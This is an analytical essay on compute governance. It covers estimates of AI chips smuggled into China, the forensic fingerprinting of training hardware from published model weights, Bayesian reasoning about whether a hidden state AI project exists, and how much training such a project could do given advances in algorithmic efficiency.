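In June 2025, CNAS estimated that smugglers had taken about 140,000 chips into China, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. That looks like a fraction of Epoch's figure, but it covers only 2024 and it counts chips, not H100e. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later started from the CNAS figure to estimate 2025. Epoch set the three side by side, with 90 percent intervals:

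| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100e | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch and CNAS give similar estimates of the number of chips for 2024. Their estimates differ more in H100e because Epoch put the share of H100s and H200s at about 83 percent, while CNAS put it at about 67 percent and counted the rest as older, slower chips. Epoch also borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

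By Epoch's count, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, but their total computing power tripled because smugglers had moved on to the B200, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. By Epoch's figures, each B200 provides about 2.5 H100e.

CNAS checked its figure against 132 listings for restricted chips that it found on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. It also estimated that smuggled chips made up about 6 percent of the inference capacity China acquired in 2024 but 10 percent of the training capacity, so the smuggled share depends on whether the chips are used for inference or training.

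### Chips rented abroad

Epoch's total leaves out chips that Chinese companies use in other countries, which even a perfect count of the chips in China would miss. For example, Nvidia is allowed to export Blackwell chips to Malaysia, where some Chinese firms use data centres remotely. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 Blackwells were being installed there for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. At 2.5 H100e each, they would total about 90,000 H100e, or about a seventh of Epoch's median estimate for all the AI chips smuggled into China over two years.

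An estimate of all rented computing power would have to add up such deals, which risks counting the same chips twice. If analysts count the Malaysian chips in both Malaysia's stock and China's capacity, the world total will be too high. It is better to keep separate figures for where the chips are and who is using them.

Rented chips are in principle easier to trace than smuggled ones, because the company renting them out has invoices and knows how much electricity the customer used. But to get this information, a government needs the cooperation of that company or of the country where the data center is located, and the customer named on the lease may be a shell company. Rented capacity can also disappear quickly if a government changes the rules, as the United States did in November, whereas smuggled chips already in China keep working regardless of US rules.

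### China's official total

The Chinese government publishes a national figure for computing capacity, but it is easy to misread. On 21 April 2026 Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, presented data putting China's "intelligent computing" capacity at 1,882 exaflops in March, according to 陳, in *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍*. An exaflop is 10^18 FLOP per second. The South China Morning Post reported that this was some 6,000 times higher than the figure for China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Some experts suspected a huge hidden pool of computing power.

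Most of that gap arises because the Top500 tests machines in double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits, while AI chips mostly work with 16 bits or fewer and so perform many more operations per second. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a republished version of the Post's article, explains that 1,882 exaflops would fall to roughly 120 to 230 on the Top500 standard. That cuts the figure by a factor of 8 to 16.

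The ranking was also a poor baseline because entry is voluntary. Jack Dongarra, one of its founders, said that China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines. Then in June, a machine in Shenzhen called LineShine entered in first place with 2.198 exaflops (TOP500, 2026). It uses no AI accelerators. Dividing 1,882 by LineShine's score alone gives about 860, so one new entry removed most of the supposed 6,000-fold gap.

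Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives China's official capacity at the end of 2025, the date of Epoch's estimate, as 1.59 million petaflops. That is about 1.6 million H100e if officials counted 16-bit operations, but only about 800,000 if they counted 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs about twice as fast. Epoch's figures imply a total of about 1.9 million H100e, or between 1.5 and 2.8 million across its interval for smuggled chips. The 16-bit figure falls within that range, while the 8-bit figure is lower than Epoch's estimate for legal and domestic chips alone.

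This is a loose check, because it is unclear whether the official total includes smuggled chips in private hands. The growth rate raises a further doubt. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the capacity at the end of June without stating the precision, and Exame reports that it was up 177 percent in a year. That would mean an increase of about 1,400 exaflops, or 1.4 million H100e on the 16-bit reading, which is more than China had legally bought or made in total by the end of 2025. Domestic factories and smugglers may have made this possible, but officials may also have widened what they count, and the totals alone can't show which happened.

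### Traces in published models

Published model weights offer a check that doesn't depend on indictments, sellers or ministries. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, found in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* that there was no public sign of the chips behind more than 40 percent of the models it analysed. On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published a way to recover some of that information in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

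A model's starting weights look random, but software generates them from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. PyTorch, the software most developers use, splits this work among the chip's cores, so the number of cores affects where each value ends up. In *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, Kasanmascheff repeats DePue's simplified example, in which one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers it fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Chips from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, have 132 cores, while Blackwells have 148 or 152.

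Training changes most of the starting values, but a few survive, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and core layout for any that would reproduce the surviving values. He found Blackwell patterns in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, all released since April 2026. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper chips. He calculated that the best accidental match among so many combinations would be about 8 sigma, where sigma measures how far a result stands above random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma.

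He also tested real chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit, and an H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). For all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, the method agreed with the developer. If it were wrong for one model in eight, it would have had about a 4 percent chance of getting all 24 right.

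DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked his results, but he has not named them. His public code came with data for only five sets of weights, which did not include DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro, and by 14 November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. The sources reviewed for The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* included no comment from the companies.

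There is strong evidence about which type of chip created the starting weights. A developer could still have created them on one machine and trained the model on another, although that would be odd without a reason. An AMD chip with half of its cores switched off can also produce the same layout. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. The method is less useful for older chips because it cannot distinguish an H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China, from an H800, which DeepSeek and Moonshot said they had used, or from an H200, which Nvidia may now sell there.

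The traces do not show how many chips there were. DePue estimated that separately, from the size of each model and the amount of data its developer used. His ranges for five training runs total 2,600 to 27,000 Blackwells, and his best estimates total about 6,600 to 9,300. Fakti quoted a higher total of about 12,000, possibly because DePue revised the report on the day he published it. The Vanguard noted that the authors were not confident in these estimates.

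Even 27,000 Blackwells would be about 68,000 H100e, a tenth of Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips. The six models are therefore consistent with Epoch's estimate but only weak evidence for it. They are also consistent with very little smuggling, because the developers could have rented the chips. ByteDance's Malaysian project alone would have more Blackwells than the top of DePue's range for all five runs. The method also requires published weights, so it can't be applied to a hidden project that doesn't release its model.

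### Where the uncertainty is largest

The error in estimates of legal imports is probably small compared with the total. Estimates of domestic production could be off by a factor of two or three, but factory capacity limits the error. For smuggling, the only such limit is the number of chips Nvidia makes. Epoch's interval for smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100e wide, which is more than its estimate of all the chips China had legally bought or made.

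The uncertainty grows with time, as it did with Iran's uranium. Epoch's estimate stops at the end of 2025. If smuggling had continued at the 2025 rate, the median would have reached about 1.1 million H100e by December 2026. If it had stopped when the estimate ends, the median would still be 660,000. Prosecutors have disrupted several large operations and Washington has allowed more legal sales, so the rate may well have fallen. But Epoch reports that the Supermicro scheme was still growing and shipping Blackwells aggressively into 2026. Evidence about the detection rate would narrow the range more than another case would, because each new case adds to the known total without showing what share of the trade it represents.

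## What does it prove that no hidden project has been found?

A count of missing chips doesn't show what their owners are doing with them, so analysts also have to look for hidden projects, and most searches will find nothing. How much this should reassure a government depends on the detection probability, the chance that monitoring would find a hidden project of a given size within a given time. Finding nothing is good evidence that there is no project if the search would almost certainly have found one, but very weak evidence if the search would probably have missed it.

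### What a hidden project leaves behind

A large project needs a lot of electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the servers, networking and cooling can roughly double that. At that rate, 100,000 H100s use about 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use, although newer chips need less power for the same work. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, and satellites can often see the cooling equipment that removes it. Putting up the building and connecting it to a power supply takes months or years.

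The owner also has to buy chips, transformers and cabling, and the sellers keep records. The project needs skilled staff, who may stop publishing or move to a city where no known laboratory is hiring. Anyone who works on the project might also tell others about it.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check whether a country is keeping to a ban on advanced AI research. He works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Eight of the methods target covert projects, and he ranks whistleblowers first and intelligence gathering next. He expects secret AI research to be harder to find than past secret weapons programmes, because only chips and data centres leave a notable physical footprint and research needs few chips. He cites Barnett's finding that developers worked out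 about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so a team trying to overtake the leading models has to test its ideas on more chips, which makes its project easier to find.

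A state that shuts inspectors out doesn't erase these traces, but it leaves analysts with a weaker version of each:

| Trace | What inspectors could use | What analysts still have without them |
|---|---|---|
| Power and heat | Meter readings, visits to the machine hall | Images of power lines and cooling equipment at large sites |
| Construction | The inside of the building | The outside of the building |
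| Purchases | The owner's own records | Foreign sellers' records, customs data, informants |
| Staff | Interviews at work | Publications, job moves, intercepted messages |
| Insiders | A protected channel for reports | Defectors and recruited agents |

Monitors can detect activity at a site without knowing its purpose. At the Isfahan tunnels in Iran, the IAEA could see the traffic but not the cargo. Similarly, a satellite image of a windowless hall with a new substation shows that the site uses a lot of power, but the site could equally be a steelworks, an ordinary data centre or a hidden one.

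Scher notes that arms control agreements from SALT I, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972, to New START forbade each side to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, such as satellites. No public agreement contains such a promise about AI. Inspection rights can also go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse, but no member has ever done so.

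Evidence from human sources depends least on a state's permission. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but will also flood analysts with disinformation and noise, so secret human sources will matter more. It adds that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their agents. If both predictions are right, human sources will become more valuable and harder to run.

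### Work spread over many small sites

Dividing a project among many sites weakens most of the physical signals. Total power use stays about the same, but each site may use no more than an ordinary office building, and nobody has to build anything large. Images and grid data become much less useful, because an analyst would have to recognise a pattern across thousands of unremarkable buildings.

In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a researcher at MIRI, Scher's institute, admits that its draft treaty had not dealt adequately with this problem. The treaty would require owners to register all but very small groups of chips. The researcher built a simulator to predict how well scattered sites could train a model together, extrapolating from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried. He concluded that a developer could train a model this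 way, and MIRI tightened its definition of what owners must register. It calculates that the change nearly doubles an evader's costs and requires five times as many sites.

That leaves three ways to discover such a network. Governments would trace a very large share of existing chips when the agreement starts, so few would remain for anyone to collect in secret. Some of the technicians who maintain tens of thousands of sites could become whistleblowers. Inspectors could visit a suspicious site and find evidence that leads them to the others.

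MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep the network secret against all three methods, but this assumes a working agreement. If a state shuts inspectors out, the third method is lost and the chip count becomes an outdated baseline. That leaves whistleblowers, whose usefulness depends on how likely each insider is to report, which nobody has measured. Suppose 1,000 technicians look after the sites, and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of telling a foreign government. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 63 percent. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance, it is about 10 percent.

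Rewards might raise each technician's chance of reporting the project. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. In a state that treats the project as a military secret, these offers would have to outweigh the risk of a long prison sentence or worse. Fear in such a state would also affect all the technicians at once, so a calculation that treats their decisions as independent would overstate the chance that at least one of them reports it.

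### What two years of silence are worth

When a search finds no hidden project, an analyst can use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that one exists anyway. The analyst starts with a prior, which is the probability they gave to a hidden project before the search, and reduces it more the less likely the search was to miss one.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 countries that look exactly alike to an analyst have a hidden project, so the prior for each is 20 percent. If monitoring finds 60 percent of the remaining projects each year, 80 are still hidden after one year and 32 after two. By then the search has found nothing in 832 countries, and 32 of them, or about 4 percent, have a project. If monitoring finds only 10 percent a year, 162 projects are still hidden after two years among the 962 countries where the search found nothing. That is about 17 percent, so two years of searching have hardly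 changed the estimate.

In general:

probability now = (prior × chance of missing it) / (prior × chance of missing it + 1 − prior)

The chance of missing it is (1 − yearly detection probability) multiplied by itself once for each year of searching. Different priors give these results after two years without a find:

| Prior | Monitoring finds 10% a year | Monitoring finds 60% a year |
|---|---|---|
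| 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 20% | 17% | 4% |
| 50% | 45% | 14% |

Two analysts can therefore both estimate 4 percent for different reasons. One may have started at 20 percent and lowered the estimate because excellent monitoring found nothing, while the other thought a project unlikely from the start and has learned almost nothing since. The difference matters because the second analyst's estimate would rise sharply if a reason to suspect the rival turned up. With weak monitoring, an analyst who started at 20 percent would need more than 17 years of finding nothing to reach 4 percent.

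The detection probability also depends on how big the project is. Suppose the analyst splits the 20 percent equally between a large project, which monitoring would have a 60 percent chance of finding each year, and a small one, which it would have a 10 percent chance of finding each year. After two years without a find, the probability of a large project is about 1.8 percent and that of a small one about 9 percent. The two were equally likely at the start, but the small project is now five times as likely as the large one. A government told only the combined figure of 11 percent would not know that it should mostly prepare for a small project.

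Using an average detection rate doesn't solve this problem. In this example the average is 35 percent a year, which would put the probability of a hidden project at under 3 percent after five years without a find. The correct figure is about 7 percent, because nearly all large projects would have been found by then, but most small ones would not.

Nobody has a track record from which to calculate these rates for AI, and Epoch AI had the same problem with smuggled chips. The 60 and 10 percent here are invented, but an analyst who reports that monitoring has found nothing is relying on similar figures, even if unwritten.

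### Sources that fail together

Governments usually draw on several sources, which can seem much more reassuring than they are. Suppose satellites, customs records and informants each have a 40 percent chance of finding a given project within a year. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, so together they find about 78 percent of projects.

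Now suppose that a part of the military hidden from all three sources would run half of all possible projects, and that each source finds 80 percent of the rest. Each source alone still finds 40 percent of all projects, but together they find just under 50 percent, because they all miss the same half.

The gap grows with time. If an analyst starts with a 20 percent probability of a hidden project and assumes that the sources are independent, the probability falls to about 1 percent after two years. If the sources share the weakness, it is still about 11 percent, and more searching won't lower it, because the remaining projects are the ones that no source can detect. The simple formula above also assumes too much independence, because it treats each year as a fresh chance of finding the project. Whatever kept the project hidden last year will probably keep it hidden this year.

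Such links between sources are easy to overlook. Analysts tend to point their best satellites at places that informants have already told them about, so if the informants know nothing, the satellites will probably be pointed elsewhere. Epoch's two estimates of smuggling overlap in a similar way. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for an AI agreement, and their combined protection depends on whether one secret could defeat several of them.

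### When a lack of evidence looks like skill

The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that the rival is good at hiding things. In 2025 newspapers reported that China was building a huge military complex southwest of Beijing. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggested that the complex could conceal a data centre for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He said he had found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but added that if the Chinese Communist Party were committed to such a programme, it would of course try to conceal the evidence.

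That last remark is true, but it doesn't support the suspicion. A search will find nothing if there is no project, barring a false alarm, or if it misses a project that exists. Finding nothing is therefore never more likely with a project than without one, so it can't raise the overall probability that one exists. At most, it leaves that probability unchanged, which happens only if the project leaves no trace at all.

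Finding no hidden project can justifiably change an analyst's view of what kind of project might remain. In the example with a large and a small project, the small one accounts for half of the probability of a hidden project at first, and more than four-fifths after nothing is found. An analyst may fairly say, "If they have one, it is probably small or very well hidden," but the probability that they have one at all has fallen from 20 to 11 percent.

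If no search could detect a project, belief in it has to rest entirely on the prior. There may be good reasons for a high prior, such as a rival with a strong motive, enough missing chips and a history of secret programmes. Other people can examine these reasons, and a search that finds nothing adds no support to them.

A rival's silence is suspicious when an honest rival would have said or published something. If a laboratory has published a paper every month for years and then stops without closing, the change needs an explanation. The laboratory may have started a secret project, or it may have decided to protect its trade secrets. It is useful to compare how often each would lead a laboratory to stop publishing.

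### The estimate in Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research organisation led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to quantify how much a state could hide. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. The scenario is a recommendation, which the group calls Plan A, and it depends on neither country being able to hide enough chips to win a race in secret.

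Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would first control the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design AI chips and few factories can make them. They would then find existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help trace the rest. Finally, they would move nearly all the chips to sites the other side can audit.

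The team considered a Chinese effort to divert chips, starting one year before the deal. If both the Chinese effort and the American enforcement are competent, the team thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the amount China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation is between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power. The median estimate was about 1.5 million H100e, which does not account for the chance that monitoring finds the project later.

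The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029. The interval is then 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, and the median is 1.5 million, or 0.75 percent of the total. In one branch of the story, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25 percent. These are very large quantities by today's standards. The median is more than twice Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

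As a share of the world total, though, Plan A's estimate is optimistic about enforcement. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the bottom of its interval is about 1.3 percent. The top of Plan A's interval for what China could hide is also about 1.3 percent. The comparison is not exact, because many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary companies, and Beijing could declare them under a deal. But Plan A's estimate assumes "competent US execution", which would require the United States to track chips far better than it has so far. It also assumes a one-year head start. A state that began hiding chips three years before a deal, or that already has an untraced stock, could have more.

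The word "unambiguous" also matters, because American officials might strongly suspect a diversion long before they had indisputable evidence of it. The amount China could take without arousing any suspicion is presumably smaller than the estimate, and the amount it could take before the United States was willing to act on its suspicions may be larger.

Alexander describes the result slightly differently, as the ability to track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, with the remaining 1.5 percent hidden. The 1.5 percent figure is close to the top of the team's interval and about twice its median. It is a sensible planning assumption, but readers could easily mistake it for the best estimate. If inspectors traced 98.5 percent of 200 million H100e, about 3 million would be missing, and some of those would be broken, scrapped or miscounted. A hidden project with 1.5 million could account for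 half of the missing chips or none of them. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at large plants, where a theft can be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

The project would then have to stay hidden for more than a decade, because the team thinks a project of this size would need that long to become decisive. In the scenario, people are very confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists, because lie detectors and methods of checking AI work without exposing secrets have improved. The team thinks monitoring would very likely find a project of this size even without these advances, though it is less sure of that. Scher is more cautious about lie detection. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

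Even modest monitoring can make detection "very likely" over a decade. If that means a 90 percent chance of detection in ten years, the yearly rate only has to be about 21 percent. At that rate, two years without a find would be weak reassurance, lowering a 20 percent prior that a hidden project exists only to about 14 percent.

The team's members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they describe their uncertainty as substantial. They think more research could improve the analysis considerably, and they would like others to try.

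In the public discussion of the scenario, one critic argued for dismantling the factories that make advanced chips instead of controlling them. The critic thought espionage would then have a more than 70 percent chance of uncovering a hidden project, but didn't say over what period, which makes the figure hard to use. A 70 percent chance over two years is about 45 percent a year, while over ten years it is about 11 percent a year. That range covers nearly the whole gap between strong and weak monitoring in the worked example.

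The critic also expected neither government to attempt a hidden project, because both would by then be afraid of AI. Another participant replied that each country could still gain power by secretly building a better system than the treaty allowed. They disagreed about the prior probability of a hidden project, which no number of satellite images would settle. A member of the AI Futures Project answered that a hidden stock of 100,000 GPUs would give a state little advantage under Plan A, where the declared stock keeps growing, but might matter a great deal if everyone else had given up their chips. He thought the team's models did not make the outcome of the second case obvious. A detection probability is therefore meaningful only for a project of a stated size, and the size worth worrying about depends on how many chips everyone else has.

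### One secret building site

Monitors also sometimes report projects that don't exist. The complex that Webster wrote about is a useful case because its purpose is still uncertain even though many people have looked at it.

The Financial Times first reported on 30 January 2025, citing American officials, that China was building a large military base, according to Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*. Asia Times, relaying the report, said the site covers about 1,500 acres some 30 kilometres southwest of Beijing, and that satellite images showed at least 100 cranes working across five square kilometres. Construction Briefing (2025) reported that a former American intelligence official thought it was probably a new command centre to replace the Cold War bunkers in the Western Hills. Dennis Wilder, who used to lead the CIA's analysis of China, said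 that the site, "if confirmed", would be a sign that Beijing wanted an advanced nuclear warfighting capability, according to Defense Mirror's *China Building New Military Command Center*.

All four of these reports relay the same Financial Times article, so they amount to one source. The coverage revived in May 2026 after a French website wrote about the site again. Next Wave Wire's *Satellite Photos Renew Scrutiny of China’s ‘Military City’* (2026), a summary of other outlets' work, noted that nobody had verified what the site was for. Renny Babiarz, the imagery analyst the Financial Times had consulted, had seen signs of several possible underground facilities and said that a full assessment needed more information. Satellite photographs that Business Insider published in 2025 showed rapid construction but no overt military activity, according to Next Wave Wire's *Beijing’s Vast New ‘Military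 City’ Draws Scrutiny From Washington* (2026).

Webster's case for a hidden data centre rests on the site's size, its heavy security, the signs of underground work and a nearby lake that could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. One would expect almost all of this at a command bunker. Suppose an analyst thinks one in fifty such complexes also houses a large AI data centre. If security and tunnels are equally common at complexes with and without one, seeing them leaves the probability at 2 percent.

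Electricity would be better evidence. At the H100's rate of power consumption, 500,000 H100e would need about 700 megawatts, or 350 with chips twice as efficient. A bunker would use a small fraction of that. If analysts found a new high-voltage line to the site, and thought this four times as likely with a data centre as without one, the probability would rise from 2 percent to about 7.5 percent. Webster looked for signs of data centre infrastructure and found none in what he called a preliminary, non-specialist review, which is mild evidence against his idea. A specialist who found no unusual power supply at the finished site would have much stronger evidence, because searching one known place is far easier than searching a whole country.

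Most alarms of this kind would be false even if the analysts were very good. Suppose they examine 1,000 large, secretive sites, five of which house a hidden project. A test that flags 90 percent of the real projects and 5 percent of the innocent sites would flag four or five real projects and about 50 innocent sites, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. If the analysts required stronger evidence, the test might flag only 1 percent of the innocent sites and half of the real projects. About one alarm in five would then be real, but the chance of detecting any given project would fall from 90 percent to 50 percent.

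An agency that acts only on unambiguous evidence, to avoid false alarms, is less likely to detect a hidden project than one that follows up every suspicion. When it reports that it has found nothing, the calculation with Bayes' rule should use that lower detection probability.

An inspection would normally resolve doubts about a site, but it probably couldn't at this one. Baker and colleagues suggested that inspectors might presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. But Beijing would surely refuse to let foreigners into a wartime command centre whether or not it held AI chips, and so would Washington. An analyst would therefore learn almost nothing from a refusal. They would learn much more by measuring, from outside the fence, the power that enters the site, and the army might object to that less.

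## What could a hidden project train with its chips?

Suppose analysts measured the power entering a secret site and concluded that it held the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips. That is the size of the hidden project in the AI Futures Project's scenario, and about three-quarters of Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The analysts could estimate fairly well how much computation the site could perform, but they would be much less sure how good a model it could produce, because that also depends on the project's methods, the model it started from and what else it needed the chips for.

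### From chips to a training run

The formula for the size of a training run needs one more term here, because a project may put only some of its chips on the run:

training FLOP = H100e × 10^15 × utilisation × seconds × share of chips on the run

If all 500,000 H100e worked on one run for 90 days at 30 percent utilisation (the share of top speed achieved), they would perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. If the project gave the run a fifth of its chips and used the rest for other work, the total would be about 2.3 × 10^26. Both figures assume that the chips share a site with fast cabling. Chips scattered over many buildings would spend more time waiting for data from one another, which would lower utilisation.

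Few developers publish how much computation they used, so the figures for known models are estimates too. Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It also offered a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25 for o1, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Published estimates put Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. At 30 percent utilisation, the hidden project could perform the same amount of computation in these times:

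| Model | Estimated training FLOP | With all 500,000 H100e | With a fifth of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 7 hours | 1.5 days |
| o1 | 4 × 10^25 | 3 days | 15 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 39 days | 6 months |

Grok 4 is a poor guide to the size of the largest training runs in late 2026. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) reported that the compute used for the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. If that continued, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, four times what the hidden project could do in 90 days using all its chips. But the models trained with the most compute were often not the best. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

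The hidden project is also small compared with what a government could do openly. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that the United States could do a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if it pooled private companies' chips and spent as large a share of its GDP as it did on the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peak. That is about 170 times the compute the hidden project could use in its best 90 days.

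### The same compute with better methods

Analysts allow for differences in methods by calculating effective compute:

effective compute = training FLOP × gain in algorithmic efficiency

The gain from better training methods is measured relative to a chosen date. If methods improve threefold every year, a run of 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP achieves as much as a run of 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP would have with the methods of two years earlier.

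The same rule shows how many chips a project would need to match an existing model. The table takes a model that needed 5 × 10^26 FLOP and asks how many H100e could match it two years later, in 90 days at 30 percent utilisation, under different published rates of improvement:

| Gain per year | Gain over two years | H100e needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 214,000 |
| 3× | 9× | 24,000 |
| 6× | 36× | 6,000 |
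| 16× | 256× | 840 |
| 60× | 3,600× | 60 |

At 3× a year, the project would still need a large data centre, but at 60× it would fit in a room, and almost none of the physical signs that monitors look for would help them find it.

The other terms are uncertain too, but less so. The AI Futures Project's 80 percent interval for what China could hide runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, a factor of 14. An analyst might guess that utilisation is 20 to 40 percent (a factor of 2), that the run lasts 60 to 180 days (a factor of 3), and that it gets a tenth to a half of the chips (a factor of 5). All four terms would have to be at their extremes together to produce a 420-fold range, while the disagreement about yearly efficiency gains produces a 400-fold range on its own after two years.

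### Why the efficiency estimates differ

The figure of 3× a year is based on historical data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year, with a range of about 1.8× to 5.3×. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of making a model, so it leaves out everything developers have learned about improving a model afterwards.

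It may also average over one exceptional event in those years, when developers replaced the LSTM, an older design for language models, with the Transformer, which underlies nearly all current ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to that switch. The gains also depended on the size of the run. In small experiments, all the innovations together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8, but by extrapolation the switch to the Transformer alone would have cut it by a factor of about 350 at the compute budgets of 2023. A hidden project with few chips might therefore gain much less from a published method than a large laboratory would.

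The 6× figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study mostly by Epoch AI staff, which Google DeepMind paid for. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so the next task was to separate the two. They assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

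Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta models (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1). Models in a family differ in size but were trained with the same recipe, so any difference in capability should come from compute. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The yearly gain from better methods is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

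Because k is in the exponent, a small change in it changes the estimate a lot. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year, and from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. Over two years, those rates compound to 16× and 400×. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different, and they give an overall range of 1× to 50×. Their central estimate rose to 9× when they looked at the models with the best methods for their compute instead of the most capable models.

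The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls once someone has reached it. The researcher took models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. For each of several score levels, the researcher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate was 16× a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's own judgement was 57×, which the title rounds up.

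Ho and colleagues had excluded distilled models because the compute totals for those models omit the compute used to train the models they learned from. MIRI included them, which makes sense for estimating how little compute a follower needs to catch up, because followers do learn from existing models.

The method is fragile, as *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* acknowledges. Its estimated rates ranged from about 2× to about 30,000× a year, depending on the score level. One trend line starts with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, but training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. Without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the median was still 16× and the weighted average fell to 44×. A direct comparison of two Alibaba models also suggests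 a fast rate, about 40× a year. The newer model beat its predecessor about seven and a half months later with roughly a tenth of the compute.
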